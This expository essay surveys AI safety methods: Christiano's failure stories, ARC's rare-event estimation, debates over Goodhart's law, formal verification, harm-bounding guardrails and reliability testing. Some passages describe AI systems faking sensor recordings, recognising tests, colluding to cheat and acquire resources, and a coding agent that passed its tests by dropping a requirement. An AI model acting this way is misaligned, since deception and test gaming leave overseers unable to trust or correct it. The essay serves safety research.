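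Cryptographers assume the worst when they design codes as if an eavesdropper reads every message. They know this is rarely true, but a code that works under this assumption also works under milder ones. The assumption defines the design problem and is not a claim that anyone is listening, so a cryptographer can agree that an eavesdropper is unlikely and still design for one. However, assuming the worst can make a solvable problem look impossible.

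Marginal impact, the difference that one more unit of work makes, can also give optimists a reason to work on pessimistic assumptions they don't believe. Suppose that progress raises the chance of success, p, along an S-shaped logistic curve. A small amount of extra progress then raises p in proportion to p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when p is 50% and about 0.01 when p is 1% or 99%. The same work therefore achieves about 25 times as much at 50% as at either extreme. Shlegeris argues on this basis that a researcher who expects things to go well should concentrate on surprisingly bad scenarios, and one who expects disaster should concentrate on surprisingly good ones.

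Many unlikely hazards can together pose a serious risk. Shlegeris did not expect a terrorist to get a job labeling an AI system's training data and then poison the data, but he thought there might be a hundred scenarios as plausible as that. If each had an independent 0.1% chance of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one would be nearly 10%. So it is worthwhile for some people to eliminate such hazards one by one, even though each is unlikely.

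The planning fallacy, people's tendency to be too optimistic about their plans, is a reason to revise estimates downwards, but by itself it doesn't justify assuming the worst case.

Mary Phuong, who commented on a draft, suggested separating what to believe from what to work on. Having an opponent or mostly bad options is a reason to believe that things will go badly. Generality and marginal impact are reasons to work on the cases where things go badly, but not to expect them.

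### A proposal and a story of its failure

In *My research methodology* (2021), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano described looking for a way to train AI for which he could find no plausible story ending in egregious misalignment. He called an AI system egregiously misaligned if it strategically deceives people and resists their attempts to correct it. He mostly alternated between thinking of a training method and thinking of a story about how it fails. He rejected a method if he found even one plausible story of failure, or if the method would leave its users unable to compete economically.

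His simplest example is training from human feedback:

1. Developers train a model to predict what a set of cameras will record after each possible action.
2. People watch the predicted videos and rate them, and another model learns to predict the ratings.
3. The AI system searches for the plan whose video will get the highest rating.

In Christiano's failure story, the predictive model becomes more accurate than people's own understanding of the world, so it can predict that some plans would gain influence in ways people cannot see. The AI system could use that influence to tamper with the cameras and create a fiction that looks better than any real future. Because the system is searching for the best-looking video, it picks a plan that secretly gathers resources and fakes the recording, even though nobody gave it the goal of deceiving people.

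Christiano tests such a story by filling in the details. For example, an AI system designing a computing cluster might leave a security hole in some configuration files and send an innocent-looking email to enlist an outside attacker, who then corrupts the cluster's performance benchmarks. He drops a story if its details contradict each other or what he knows about the world.

The obvious fix is to give the raters AI assistants that point out consequences they missed. Christiano's story of how this could fail is that the system's model of the world may be too complex to divide into pieces that an assistant could check. He then considered training the system to use only models that people can understand. In his first story of how that could fail, an AI simulated the world atom by atom. This turned out to be impossible because the computer would have had to simulate itself in full detail. A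 revised story, in which the AI used a simpler model built from concepts alien to humans, remained plausible, so he went back to improving the proposal.

Christiano estimated a 25% to 50% chance of finding a method that survives. He thought researchers would at best have a persuasive case that a method was safe, rather than a literal proof, and several years in which nobody had managed to explain how it might fail. Experiments could still reveal unanticipated failures, and he expected the practical work to exceed the theoretical work by orders of magnitude.

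This method is quick because one story can rule out a whole class of proposals before anyone builds them. But a researcher's failure to think of a story is weak evidence that none exists. GE's engineers had the same problem in 1953, when they could not list every way a reactor might fail. The method can also reject proposals that would work in practice. Christiano himself thought the faked recordings were "pretty likely eventually" but far from certain.

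### Estimating a catastrophe that nobody has seen

Christiano now heads the Alignment Research Center (ARC), whose researchers want to estimate how often an AI system would cause a catastrophe, including kinds of catastrophe that never appear in tests. According to ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025), developers would build a detector that labels the system's outputs as catastrophic or harmless, estimate how often it would label an output catastrophic, and train the system to lower that estimate.

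Developers can estimate the probability of a catastrophe by running the system on many random inputs, but this takes too long if catastrophes are very rare. Suppose a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. It then happens once in 10¹⁸ cases, and developers would need roughly 10¹⁸ samples to estimate its probability. If they knew about the three conditions and their independence, they could estimate each probability separately and multiply, using about three million samples.

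As with GE's estimate for reactor shutdowns, the multiplication is wrong if the conditions share a cause. If one cause could produce all three, the true probability might be as high as one in a million, a trillion times the estimate. ARC's plan therefore depends on an analysis that finds such connections instead of assuming the conditions are independent.

ARC's researchers call an estimate mechanistic if they deduce it from a network's structure, without assuming that untested behaviour resembles tested behaviour. Suppose an algorithm tries 100 of a network's 2ⁿ possible inputs, and the output is 1 every time. A sampling algorithm would estimate the average output at 1. A mechanistic algorithm that started from an estimate of zero and found no structure to explain the results would return 100/2ⁿ. Such a low estimate seems unreasonable for an ordinary machine, but it makes more sense for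 a deceptive AI system, which might behave well in every test because it recognises the tests.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) conjectures that, with a good enough explanation of a network's structure, a mechanistic estimate can always be at least as accurate as sampling for the same amount of computing. ARC calls this the "matching sampling principle", but it is not yet fully precise because ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic". In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), ARC allows one exception to the ban on sampling. Developers may use samples to learn what users typically ask for, because that data occurs naturally and isn't optimised to fool anyone, while training may have optimised a network's weights to do so.

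Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, tested the approach on simple networks with random weights. Their algorithm starts from the known distribution of the inputs and works through the layers in turn, without ever running the network. For each layer, it approximates the averages, covariances and higher-order measures of how far the values depart from a bell curve. In theory, for a fixed number of layers and a small enough target error, its computing time grows in proportion to the network's width, while the time for sampling grows with the square of the width.

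The algorithm estimated probabilities of around one in 570,000 with an error below 30%, using about as much computing as 5,695 samples would take. That many samples would have only about a 1% chance of including even one such event. The algorithm continued to outperform the alternatives until events were nearly 100 times rarer.

The accuracy is an average over networks with random weights, so this is not a worst-case guarantee. An opponent who chose the weights could make the estimate badly wrong, and Wu and colleagues list trained and adversarially chosen networks as open problems. With eight hidden layers, the most detailed version of the algorithm did worse than sampling. In *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, Hilton (2026) compares the result to part of the base case of a proof by induction and expects the next step, to trained networks, to be much more difficult. In *Announcing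 the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) offered at least $100,000 in prizes for better algorithms, still for random networks. AIcrowd, which runs the contest with ARC, calls the problem of trained networks "remarkably hard".

Most cryptographers believe a programmer can scramble a program so thoroughly that no feasible analysis of its code would reveal more than its inputs and outputs do. If training hid a network's workings that well, studying the finished weights would be hopeless, so the Alignment Research Center (ARC) plans to record structure as it forms during training. As of 2026, ARC's researchers did not fully understand a single non-trivial example of using such records, and ARC describes continued failure to find good examples as "a huge red flag".

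By contrast, Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which studies how networks work internally, explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that it had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to practical problems on which it can measure progress by experiment. According to Patel's *Paul Christiano* (2026), Christiano thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence.

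### The case against reasoning in the limit

Hendrycks and Woodside, who proposed Pragmatic AI Safety, accept that imagining an all-powerful AI system can be useful. They object to basing all research on that scenario, partly because they think doing so rests on a misreading of Goodhart's law. The economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. For example, exam results may be a good measure of learning until a school starts paying its teachers based on them. Some AI researchers conclude that any measure of good behaviour will fail once a sufficiently capable system optimises for it. Hendrycks and Woodside reply that Goodhart described a tendency, and that if the law had no exceptions, nobody could safely direct a capable AI system towards any goal.

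Simple algebra supports them if the error in a proxy is limited. Let V be the true value of an outcome and P its score on the proxy, and suppose that P and V never differ by more than ε. An optimiser that picks the outcome with the highest P will get a V at most 2ε below the best available, because the proxy can overrate the chosen outcome by at most ε and underrate the best one by at most ε. This limit holds however powerful the optimiser is. But if the error has no limit, a more thorough search may find outcomes with a higher P and a lower V. Christiano's faked recording is an example, since a fiction can look far better than anything real. The dispute over Goodhart's law therefore comes down to whether developers can limit the error everywhere an AI system can search.

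Hendrycks and Woodside also distinguish precise rules from standards such as "reasonable" or "in good faith". Companies find loopholes in tax law because it consists mostly of rules. Murder defendants rarely escape through a loophole in the definition of homicide, because judges and juries use their own understanding to apply the law. An AI judge might supervise another AI system in a similar way, as long as that system is not much more intelligent than the judge.

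People who reason in the limit often assume that the attacker has unlimited ability while the defender's ability stays the same. Hendrycks and Woodside argue that the gap between attacker and defender matters more than the attacker's ability alone. Large companies do not usually hire assassins to kill their competitors' executives, partly because governments are powerful too. AI watchdogs and lie detectors could similarly restrain powerful AI systems. Hendrycks and Woodside recognise that this argument holds only if no single AI system is far more capable than all the others and the defending systems do not collude with the ones they monitor.

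Some recent evidence suggests that defenders can improve quickly. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents develop training methods against ten known faults, including deception and flattery. The best of these methods did better than 28 experienced human researchers, who had up to eight hours each. The agents' methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger than the one the agents had trained. But Chen and colleagues chose faults that public benchmarks can measure. A misaligned system that hides its faults from the benchmarks is a harder problem, and an AI researcher's own mistakes could also go unnoticed when working on it.

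*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) describes groups of AI agents at OpenAI that coordinated in 2026 to cheat on tasks and acquire resources and internet access. This doesn't prove that an AI monitor would collude with the system it was monitoring, but developers can no longer treat cooperation among misbehaving AI agents as a remote possibility.

Hendrycks and Woodside also argue that defenders can succeed by making attacks too expensive. Suppose a flaw in the one-in-a-million program is worth $10,000 to an attacker and each try costs one cent. Three million random tries would cost $30,000, so a rational attacker would not bother. But if the program's responses are as informative as the clicks of the lock, sixty tries are enough, and they cost sixty cents. The defender may therefore gain more by making the responses less informative or limiting the number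 of tries than by making the flaw ten times rarer. Assuming an unlimited opponent hides the value of these partial measures, because every option then has the same worst case, as with the war in the bank example, and minimax cannot rank them.

Making an attack harder or riskier works less well against an opponent who has a great deal to gain or almost nothing to lose by trying. An AI system that could take control of its own future might accept great risk or loss for the chance to do so.

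### What a more capable opponent can find

The main reply to Hendrycks and Woodside is that an opponent much more capable than the defenders will find any remaining gap. On this view, partial defences work today because attackers and defenders are roughly equal, which may not last. *The Problem* (Bensinger et al., 2025) points out that AI programs for the board game Go went within a year from never winning a match against a professional to never losing one. If AI systems pass human ability as quickly in hacking or persuasion, human defenders may have little time to catch up. AI defenders could help only if people had good reason to trust them.

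Encryption provides a partial test of this reply. Hendrycks and Woodside had cited RSA, a widely used method of encrypting internet traffic, as an example of security without a proof, since nobody has shown that breaking it is impossible. *AI Discoveries Prompt Urgent Call to Strengthen Encryption* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that on 2 December 2026 the US government announced that AI companies had made discoveries affecting the security of some cryptographic systems in use. A few days later, Anthropic and OpenAI said that each had found weaknesses in cryptography that protects the internet. A better search had found weaknesses in methods that withstood human attackers. But the companies were working with the government in response, so this time the stronger search helped the defenders.

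Even an opponent with unlimited ability can succeed only if the defence has a gap. No player can force a win at noughts and crosses against someone who has learned the correct replies, because the game is small enough for the defender to cover every case. Go is far too large for that, and so is the range of things an AI system connected to the internet could do. Developers who assume the worst about an opponent therefore have a strong reason to restrict the system to a set of actions small enough that they can check every case, if possible by formal proof.

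## What can a proof of safety promise?

Formal verification is the work of writing and checking formal proofs about a system. Such a proof can cover more cases than anyone could test, which makes it attractive when an opponent is searching for the one case that fails. But the proof applies to a mathematical description of the system, and people still have to make sure that the real system matches that description.

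### A tank that cannot overflow

Suppose a tank can hold ten units of water and starts with five. Zero, one or two units flow in each minute. At the start of every minute, a controller reads the level. If the level is seven units or more, the controller opens a drain that removes three units during that minute.

This description is the model. The specification is that the level never goes above ten. To prove it, consider how full the tank can be at the end of a minute:

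- If the minute starts with six units or fewer, at most two flow in, so it ends with eight or fewer.
- If the minute starts with seven or eight units, the drain removes three and at most two flow in, so it ends with seven or fewer.

A minute that starts at eight or below therefore ends at eight or below. Since the tank starts at five, every minute starts at eight or below, and the inflow during that minute can raise the level to ten at most. An hour has 3⁶⁰ possible sequences of inflow, about 4 × 10²⁸, and this short proof covers all of them.

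A computer can check a proof if someone writes it out in enough detail. Nesterov (2026), in *Can AI truly prove anything?*, gives the mathematician David Hilbert's definition of a proof as a list of statements, each of which is either an axiom or follows from two earlier statements, "A" and "A implies B". Checking the list is mechanical, so a fairly small program can do it. Proof assistants such as Lean, Isabelle and Rocq contain such a program. Their users have to trust the checker, but not whoever wrote the proof.

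Some useful specifications are as short as the one for the tank. *Maybe we've been thinking about verification backwards* (Lorica, 2026) describes lean-zip, a compression program with a Lean proof that decompressing compressed data always returns the original.

### The record in software

The standard example of a verified program is seL4, a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that controls what other programs may do. Its developers wrote an abstract specification of how the kernel should respond to each request, then proved in stages that the C code behaves that way. *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives its size as 8,700 lines of C and about 600 of assembly language. The proof is roughly 200,000 lines long and took about 20 person-years. *Prediction* (2025), an essay on AI and verification, calculates this as 23 lines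 of proof and half a person-day for every line of code.

In return, the developers excluded whole classes of bug. Engineers have used seL4 on an autonomous helicopter, where its proofs show that untrusted software cannot interfere with critical software. But as *A Survey of Security Research for Operating Systems* (2026) points out, seL4 leaves complex jobs such as memory management to programs outside the kernel, and the proof does not cover those programs. The verified version also runs on only one processor core, and its proof leaves out devices that write directly to memory.

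In 2017 Pedro Fonseca and colleagues found more than a dozen bugs in IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three verified distributed systems, which have to keep data consistent across several computers. *Specifying Paxos for System Builders* (2026) says these bugs were in the formal specifications and proofs, not in the original protocols. Fonseca and colleagues traced them to assumptions on which the verified code relied, mostly where it interacted with unverified code. If a proof assumes that a computer saves a file either completely or not at all, but the unverified code that saves it can stop halfway, users can lose data even if every step of the proof is correct.

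Despite these bugs, verification had apparently prevented errors in the protocols, which are notoriously easy to get wrong. The remaining errors were concentrated in a much smaller area, and an engineer who knows this can focus tests there.

### Proofs that begin with "if"

Some proofs openly depend on an unproved assumption. A famous assumption of this kind is the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which concerns 3-SAT, the problem of setting true-or-false variables to satisfy a list of conditions that each involve three variables. The hypothesis is that solving 3-SAT with n variables takes at least 2^(δn) steps in the worst case, for some fixed δ above zero. Theorists have used it to prove that, if it is true, many other problems have no fast algorithm.

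In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI-written refutation of the hypothesis with a proof in Lean. Anthropic posted its own algorithm, whose running time eventually grows more slowly than any such exponential. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow reported in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that researchers posted simpler proofs within days.

The conditional proofs are still valid and would still pass a computer check, but they no longer show that the other problems are hard. Much can depend on such an assumption. With 1,000 variables and a δ of 0.1, the hypothesis implies that a solution takes about 2¹⁰⁰ steps, or 10³⁰, which is far beyond any computer. An algorithm that took 2^√n steps would need about three billion, which a laptop could do in a few seconds. The refutation is about growth for very large n, so it does not by itself make any particular problem easy in practice. But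 security proofs often have the same form. They show that nobody can break a code in a reasonable time if a certain problem is hard, so they don't show that the code is safe if that problem turns out to be easy.

Because the theorists had written their assumption down, they could tell after the refutation which results were no longer proven. Engineers have no such record to check when an assumption is implicit in their model.

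### What AI has done to the price

For decades, the cost of writing proofs limited formal verification to a few small, critical programs. In 2026, AI agents reduced that cost by more than a factor of ten in at least some projects.

Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026), in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, verified xv6, a small Unix-like operating system used for teaching. Their agents wrote nearly all of the proof. One result is that if a user types "echo hello world", the computer can display only "hello world" or one of a list of error messages. This holds however the work of eight processor cores overlaps, and even if the power fails at any moment. It also holds for the compiled program that the processor runs, so nobody has to trust the compiler. The work found 11 bugs in xv6, some of which could crash it.

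In *SafeJIT*, Ebner (2026) used agents to build and verify a small engine for running JavaScript, the language of web pages. Such engines translate programs into machine code as the programs run, and attackers often exploit mistakes in that translation. Ebner's proof shows that the engine never crashes, whatever program it receives, but not that it computes the right answers.

| System | Lines of code | Lines of proof | Human effort |
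|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 | 8,700 | 200,000 | About 20 person-years |
| xv6 | 6,657 | 1.6 million | Two people, 102 days |
| SafeJIT | 6,500 | 485,000 | One person, 29 days |

Kaashoek and Zeldovich spent at most about one person-day per 33 lines of code, assuming both worked every day, compared with one per two lines for seL4. That is roughly one-sixteenth of the effort per line, though the comparison is loose because the proofs cover different properties. They paid less than $3,000 for AI subscriptions, plus computer rental. Ebner did even less work, writing about 180 prompts, 68 of which were some version of "Excellent work, please continue!"

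The saving may be larger in mathematics. OpenAI took 17 hours to put its own 166-page paper into a form that a computer can check. *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (2026) includes a guess that people would need 132,800 hours to do the same.

A verified program is also easier to change when an agent can write the proofs. Any edit to xv6 changes the compiled program and breaks many proofs, and few human experts would want to repair them every time. Kaashoek and Zeldovich moved to a new version of the code 26 times. The typical update took an agent 35 minutes and two prompts, and the longest they measured took about 12 hours. Developers can now fix a mistake and renew the guarantee on the same day. At least for small programs, they have less need to choose between proving a design safe and improving it in steps.

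### What stays hard when proving is cheap

Tolmach and Klaus argue in *The proof is in the spec* (2026) that the bottleneck has moved to specifications, models and assumptions. Their employer sells verification services, so they have an interest in making this claim, but the record of 2026 supports it.

A controller that never closes the drain would meet the specification by keeping the tank from overflowing, but the tank would be useless. Lorica describes a coding agent that passed all its tests and made a database six times faster by dropping the requirement to store the data. An optimiser will use whatever freedom the specification leaves, so the person who writes it has to think of requirements that seem too obvious to mention.

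*Modern Software Engineering with Verification Agents* (2026) expects engineers to stop reading code and focus on whether a specification of perhaps 25 lines captures what they want. That may be realistic for a compression program. For the xv6 operating system, the definitions behind the main theorem run to 4,627 lines, not counting a description of the processor more than four times as long. Nobody can check at a glance that they all mean what they should.

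Kaashoek and Zeldovich almost missed a serious mistake of this kind. Their agents had proved a theorem about recovery from crashes. The theorem was true but worthless, because it assumed that the computer restarted with a fresh disk instead of the disk as the crash had left it. An agent had recorded the problem in a long design document, which the researchers had not read in full. They learned of it only when they asked whether any work remained unfinished.

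In SafeJIT, the mistakes were in the model of the computer. After the engine writes new machine code, some processors may keep using old instructions until the engine requests a refresh. That request can fail, and the engine ignored the failure. The proof did not reveal this because the model left out the processor's store of old instructions. The model also assumed that Linux never uses certain high memory addresses, which it sometimes does. An agent based on a different AI model found both problems in minutes when Ebner asked it to attack his safety claim. Once he corrected the model of the computer, the proofs failed at exactly the code that needed fixing.

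Tests can also expose a bad model. Kaashoek and Zeldovich ran 77 small programs on real or emulated hardware, compared the results with their model, and found 35 discrepancies. In one, the disk could complete requests in a different order than they had assumed.

The proof-checking software needs scrutiny too. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* reports a memory error in the Lean software that runs underneath a verified compression program. Lean has also had a bug that could let it accept an invalid proof, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), which recommends extra tests for AI-written Lean files. When an AI system translates an argument from English into Lean, the translation may have a different meaning. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) gives several examples. In such cases, checking the Lean version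 doesn't show that the English argument is correct.

People still have to supply some of the ideas. When Kaashoek and Zeldovich gave an agent a goal they did not fully understand, the agent could spend days adding lemmas without getting closer to it. They then threw the work away and started again with a more precise goal, and in three cases they went through three rounds.

### Guaranteed safe AI

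All of these proofs are about computer programs, whose rules people can write down. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, want to extend the method to AI systems that act in the world. Their proposal has three components:

- The **world model** is a mathematical description of how the AI system's outputs affect its surroundings.
- The **safety specification** is a mathematical description of which effects are acceptable.
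- The **verifier** produces a proof, or a bound on the probability of failure, that the system meets the specification in the world model.

One example is a machine that makes DNA to order. It would make a sequence only if the verifier could show that the risk of harmful use was below a conservative limit.

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that tests cannot give this kind of assurance. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before releasing it, yet users got around its safeguards within a day. Like the Alignment Research Center, they worry about AI systems that recognise tests. They cite bridges as a precedent. About a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and engineers later used better theory to bring the rate below 0.4% per decade. But engineers presumably learned part of that theory from the collapses, which makes the comparison weaker support for their case.

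Andrew Dickson has written the most detailed criticism of the proposal. He objects that a proof applies to symbols, and that we have no complete set of symbolic rules for physics, chemistry or biology. When engineers verified software for the Perseverance Mars lander, they proved that the program was free of certain design errors, but not that the lander would land. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one analysis software accounts for only about a fifth of the risk.

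Dickson thinks the DNA example is out of reach. He argues that predicting precisely whether a new virus would harm people would require simulating years of its activity inside a human body. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. He also doubts that anyone could measure the starting conditions well enough, and expects any guarantees to hold only for short periods.

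*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* concedes that the guarantees are about a model, but argues that the model can be imprecise as long as it is correct. The tank model, for example, predicts only that between zero and two units of water will flow in, and the proof works for any amount in that range. Engineers call such a model a sound overapproximation, because it allows everything that can happen and perhaps some things that cannot. It doesn't require a full simulation or exact starting conditions.

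The reply also argues that a proof can put a limit on a probability without establishing certainty. For instance, a verifier might prove that the chance of a part exceeding 15°C is at most 1%. A guarantee that lasts only a short time can be useful if the system has to shut down or switch to a safe mode unless the verifier renews the guarantee in time.

Using a vaguer model answers the demand for perfect prediction, but it supports weaker conclusions. If a storm might bring four units of water a minute, the model of the tank has to allow for it, and then the proof fails. The owner has to build a bigger drain or give up the guarantee. A model that allows for everything biologists don't know about a new DNA sequence might prevent the machine from ever making anything. The reply gives the example of a table-tennis robot that Google DeepMind trained in a simulation, where three imaginary springs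 stood in for the bat's soft rubber. The robot beats most people, but according to the reply, nobody has proved a limit on the simulation's error.

The proposal therefore looks most promising where engineers can put firm limits on what the surroundings will do, as they often can for a railway junction or a power grid, and least promising for biology and human persuasion, which matter most in many accounts of catastrophe. Dickson adds that opponents can look for gaps between the model and the world, as well as the gaps in testing that advocates give as the reason proofs are necessary. The reply does not fully answer this point.

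### A bound for each action

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) describes a guardrail that would check each action an AI system proposes. The guardrail would calculate an upper bound on the probability that the action causes harm, and block the action if the bound is too high. This is a weaker aim than proving that the system is safe in general.

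The difficulty is that nobody knows the true theory of how the world works. Suppose three theories fit the data so far:

| Theory | Probability of the theory, given the data | Chance of harm if the theory is true | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 0.1% | 0.0009 |
| B | 9% | 20% | 0.018 |
| C | 1% | 90% | 0.009 |

The most probable theory puts the risk at 0.1%, which could be a serious underestimate. The most alarming theory puts it at 90%, but a guardrail that always used the most alarming theory would block almost everything, since some far-fetched theory nearly always predicts disaster. Bengio and colleagues pick the theory with the largest product of its probability and the risk it predicts. Here that is B, so the bound is 20%, and a guardrail with a limit of 1% would block the action.

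The reason this works takes only a little algebra. Write p for the probability of a theory and h for the chance of harm it predicts. The cautious theory c has the largest product, so its product is at least as large as that of the true theory t:

p(c) × h(c) ≥ p(t) × h(t), and therefore h(c) ≥ h(t) × p(t)/p(c).

Once the data make the true theory the most probable, p(t)/p(c) is at least 1, and the bound h(c) is at least as high as the true risk h(t).

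Before then, the bound can be wrong. If theory C is true, the real risk is 90% but the guardrail's figure is 20%. Bengio and colleagues prove that with enough independent observations from an unchanging source, the true theory almost certainly becomes the most probable one, but their result doesn't specify how many observations are enough. It also requires the true theory to be among those considered and to start with a probability above zero. For data that are not independent, they prove bounds that hold only with a certain probability.

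In *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, Bengio lists conditions the guardrail would have to meet before anyone could use it. It must not be so cautious that it blocks useful work, and a computer must be able to do the calculation. So far the team has done the exact calculation only in toy examples, and developers would probably have to train a neural network to approximate it. An AI agent might then learn to find actions whose risk the network underestimates, which would expose the guardrail to the same deliberate search for weaknesses as any other defence.

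In *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems*, He, Fan and colleagues (2025) also settle for less than certainty, in their case for robots and self-driving vehicles. They consider it impractical to prove that a car will never crash. They argue that developers should instead prove that the car's average failure rate, over all the situations it will meet, is below a threshold, then improve the car, prove a lower threshold, and repeat. For robots that handle objects, they cite a threshold of one failure per 10,000 items.

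This directly combines the two approaches, since each round of iterative risk reduction ends in a proof. But the proof is not a worst-case guarantee, because some situations may still cause a crash. It also depends on how often each situation arises, so a car that is safe on average in one city may not be in another. He and his colleagues suggest assuming the worst that can reasonably be expected of anything that reacts to the vehicle, such as people who try to provoke it into a mistake. Their article is a research plan, and they say that nobody has yet shown a self-driving car to be free of crashes.

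### A simple system that can overrule a complex one

In run-time assurance, engineers leave the complex system unproved and verify a simpler one that can take over from it.

Suppose the owner of the tank wants an AI system to operate the drain, perhaps to save water for dry days, but nobody can prove much about the AI system. The owner lets it control the drain freely while the level is six or below. At seven or above, a simple switch overrides the AI system and opens the drain. The earlier proof still works because a minute that starts at six or below ends at eight or below whether the drain is open or shut, and at seven or eight the switch opens the drain. So the tank cannot overflow, even if the AI system is trying to flood the building, provided it cannot tamper with the switch, the sensor or the drain.

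*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* describes a general form of this design, the simplex architecture. An advanced controller runs the system as long as a simpler backup could still bring it to safety. Engineers only have to check, a step or two ahead, that the backup could still recover, rather than verify that everything the advanced controller does is safe over the long run. A monitor can also compare events with the model's predictions and hand control to the backup when they diverge, which gives some protection against a faulty model.

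Military aircraft already use a version of this. In 2014 the US Air Force began fitting F-16 fighters with the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System. The system continually predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a digital map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent and the pilot has not reacted, it rolls the aircraft upright, pulls up and returns control. The pilot takes the place of the complex, unverified controller. In 2016 the system pulled an F-16 out of a dive over Arizona after a student pilot passed out in a turn. The system intervenes only at almost the last moment, because pilots who fly low on purpose would switch it off if it kept interrupting them.

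The system works because the ground stays where the map shows it, and because pulling up is nearly always safe. To protect people from an AI agent with internet access, engineers would need a similar backup action that makes the situation safe and remains available after any mistake. Often no such action exists. Nobody can take back a password after the agent has sent it to a stranger, so the simpler system would have to detect the danger before the message goes out.

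## How much safety can testing show?

Engineers who cannot prove that a system is safe usually test it. Tests are good at finding common failures, and a few hundred trials will show whether a program fails more than once in a hundred uses. Rarer failures take more trials to rule out, and no one can run enough trials to show that a system meets the failure rates aviation regulators demand.

### The rule of three

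Suppose a system fails with probability p in each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To get a 95% upper bound on p, we look for the value at which such a clean run would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, and therefore n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p ≈ 3/n, which is known as the rule of three. After 300 trials without a failure, a tester can say with 95% confidence that the system fails less than once in 100 trials. If the true failure rate were higher, 300 trials without a failure would occur less than 5% of the time. This confidence level differs from the probability that the system meets the limit, which also depends on what the tester knew beforehand.

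The rule also works for hours of operation. Aviation's usual limit for a catastrophic failure is one in a billion flight hours, so a manufacturer would need three billion hours without a failure to show that a machine meets this limit. That is about 340,000 years on one machine, or 34 years on 10,000 machines. A single failure, even through bad luck, raises the requirement to about 4.7 billion hours. A full year without a failure on one machine shows only that the rate is below about one failure in 2,900 hours.

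### Shortcuts that fall short

The classic statement of the problem for software is *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), by the NASA engineers Butler and Finelli. Software faults are part of the program and do not come from wear, but the inputs that trigger them arrive unpredictably, so software can have a failure rate. Butler and Finelli took a target of one failure in a billion ten-hour flights. A system that just met this target would run for an average of 1.14 million years before failing.

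Fixing each bug as it appears and extrapolating from the improvement would still take too long, because testing removes the most frequent bugs first and each remaining one takes longer to find. In one experimental program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth, with each fix cutting it by a factor of about four on average. If that trend continued, the program would reach the target after 23 fixes, but at ten inputs a second, finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years. For the six programs that Butler and Finelli examined, the last bug would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years to appear.

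Another shortcut is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the majority output. As with GE's estimate for reactor shutdowns, the calculated failure rate is reliable only if the versions fail independently, and testers cannot confirm that they do. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours, and two fail together once in 10 million hours because their programmers made the same mistake. A hundred years of testing would probably show no joint failure. An engineer who assumed independence would calculate a failure rate more than 300 times too low. When John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

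Faster computers help more. Engineers who could simulate flights at 1,000 times normal speed on 1,000 computers would complete three billion hours in about four months. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a review of an argument they first made some twenty years earlier, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) accept that simulation has made far more extensive testing possible. The doubt is then about the simulator and the test oracle, the procedure that decides whether each answer was right, since more testing won't reveal a kind of wrong answer that the oracle misses.

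For this reason Littlewood and Strigini reject the idea, which others had attributed to them, that testing has a fixed numerical limit such as one failure in 10,000 uses. The limit depends on the system. A nuclear shutdown system may need only a few lines of code and rarely has to act, so engineers can simulate many emergencies quickly. An air traffic control network is much harder to test. Requirements have also become stricter. They allowed the shutdown system of Britain's Sizewell B reactor at most one failure in 10 million demands, but allowed a later British design at most one in a billion.

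### Other evidence

Butler and Finelli saw two options and disliked both. Regulators could accept a failure rate high enough to measure, or they could stop expecting experiments to establish the rate. They argued that when the target is this strict, no experiment could show whether formal verification or multiple versions works better, so even that choice has to rest on reasoning or extrapolation.

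Littlewood and Strigini recommend combining several kinds of evidence, including realistic tests, formal proofs, redundancy and the record of similar systems. They want engineers to design a system from the start so that it is easy to test and its properties are easy to prove. But they found that the combined evidence often fell short of the requirement by several orders of magnitude. A regulator can then refuse permission, allow the system with limited confidence, or set a looser limit for its first years of service. They consider setting a looser limit a political decision about acceptable risk, which engineers should not disguise by overstating the evidence.

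They also recommend estimating the probability that a program contains no faults, which they call the "probability of perfection". Good design and proofs are evidence that a program has no faults, but they provide little evidence about whether a faulty program fails once in a million hours or once in a billion. The probability of perfection is most useful for systems with long lives, because a program with a 99% chance of being perfect has at least a 99% chance of never failing, however long it runs.

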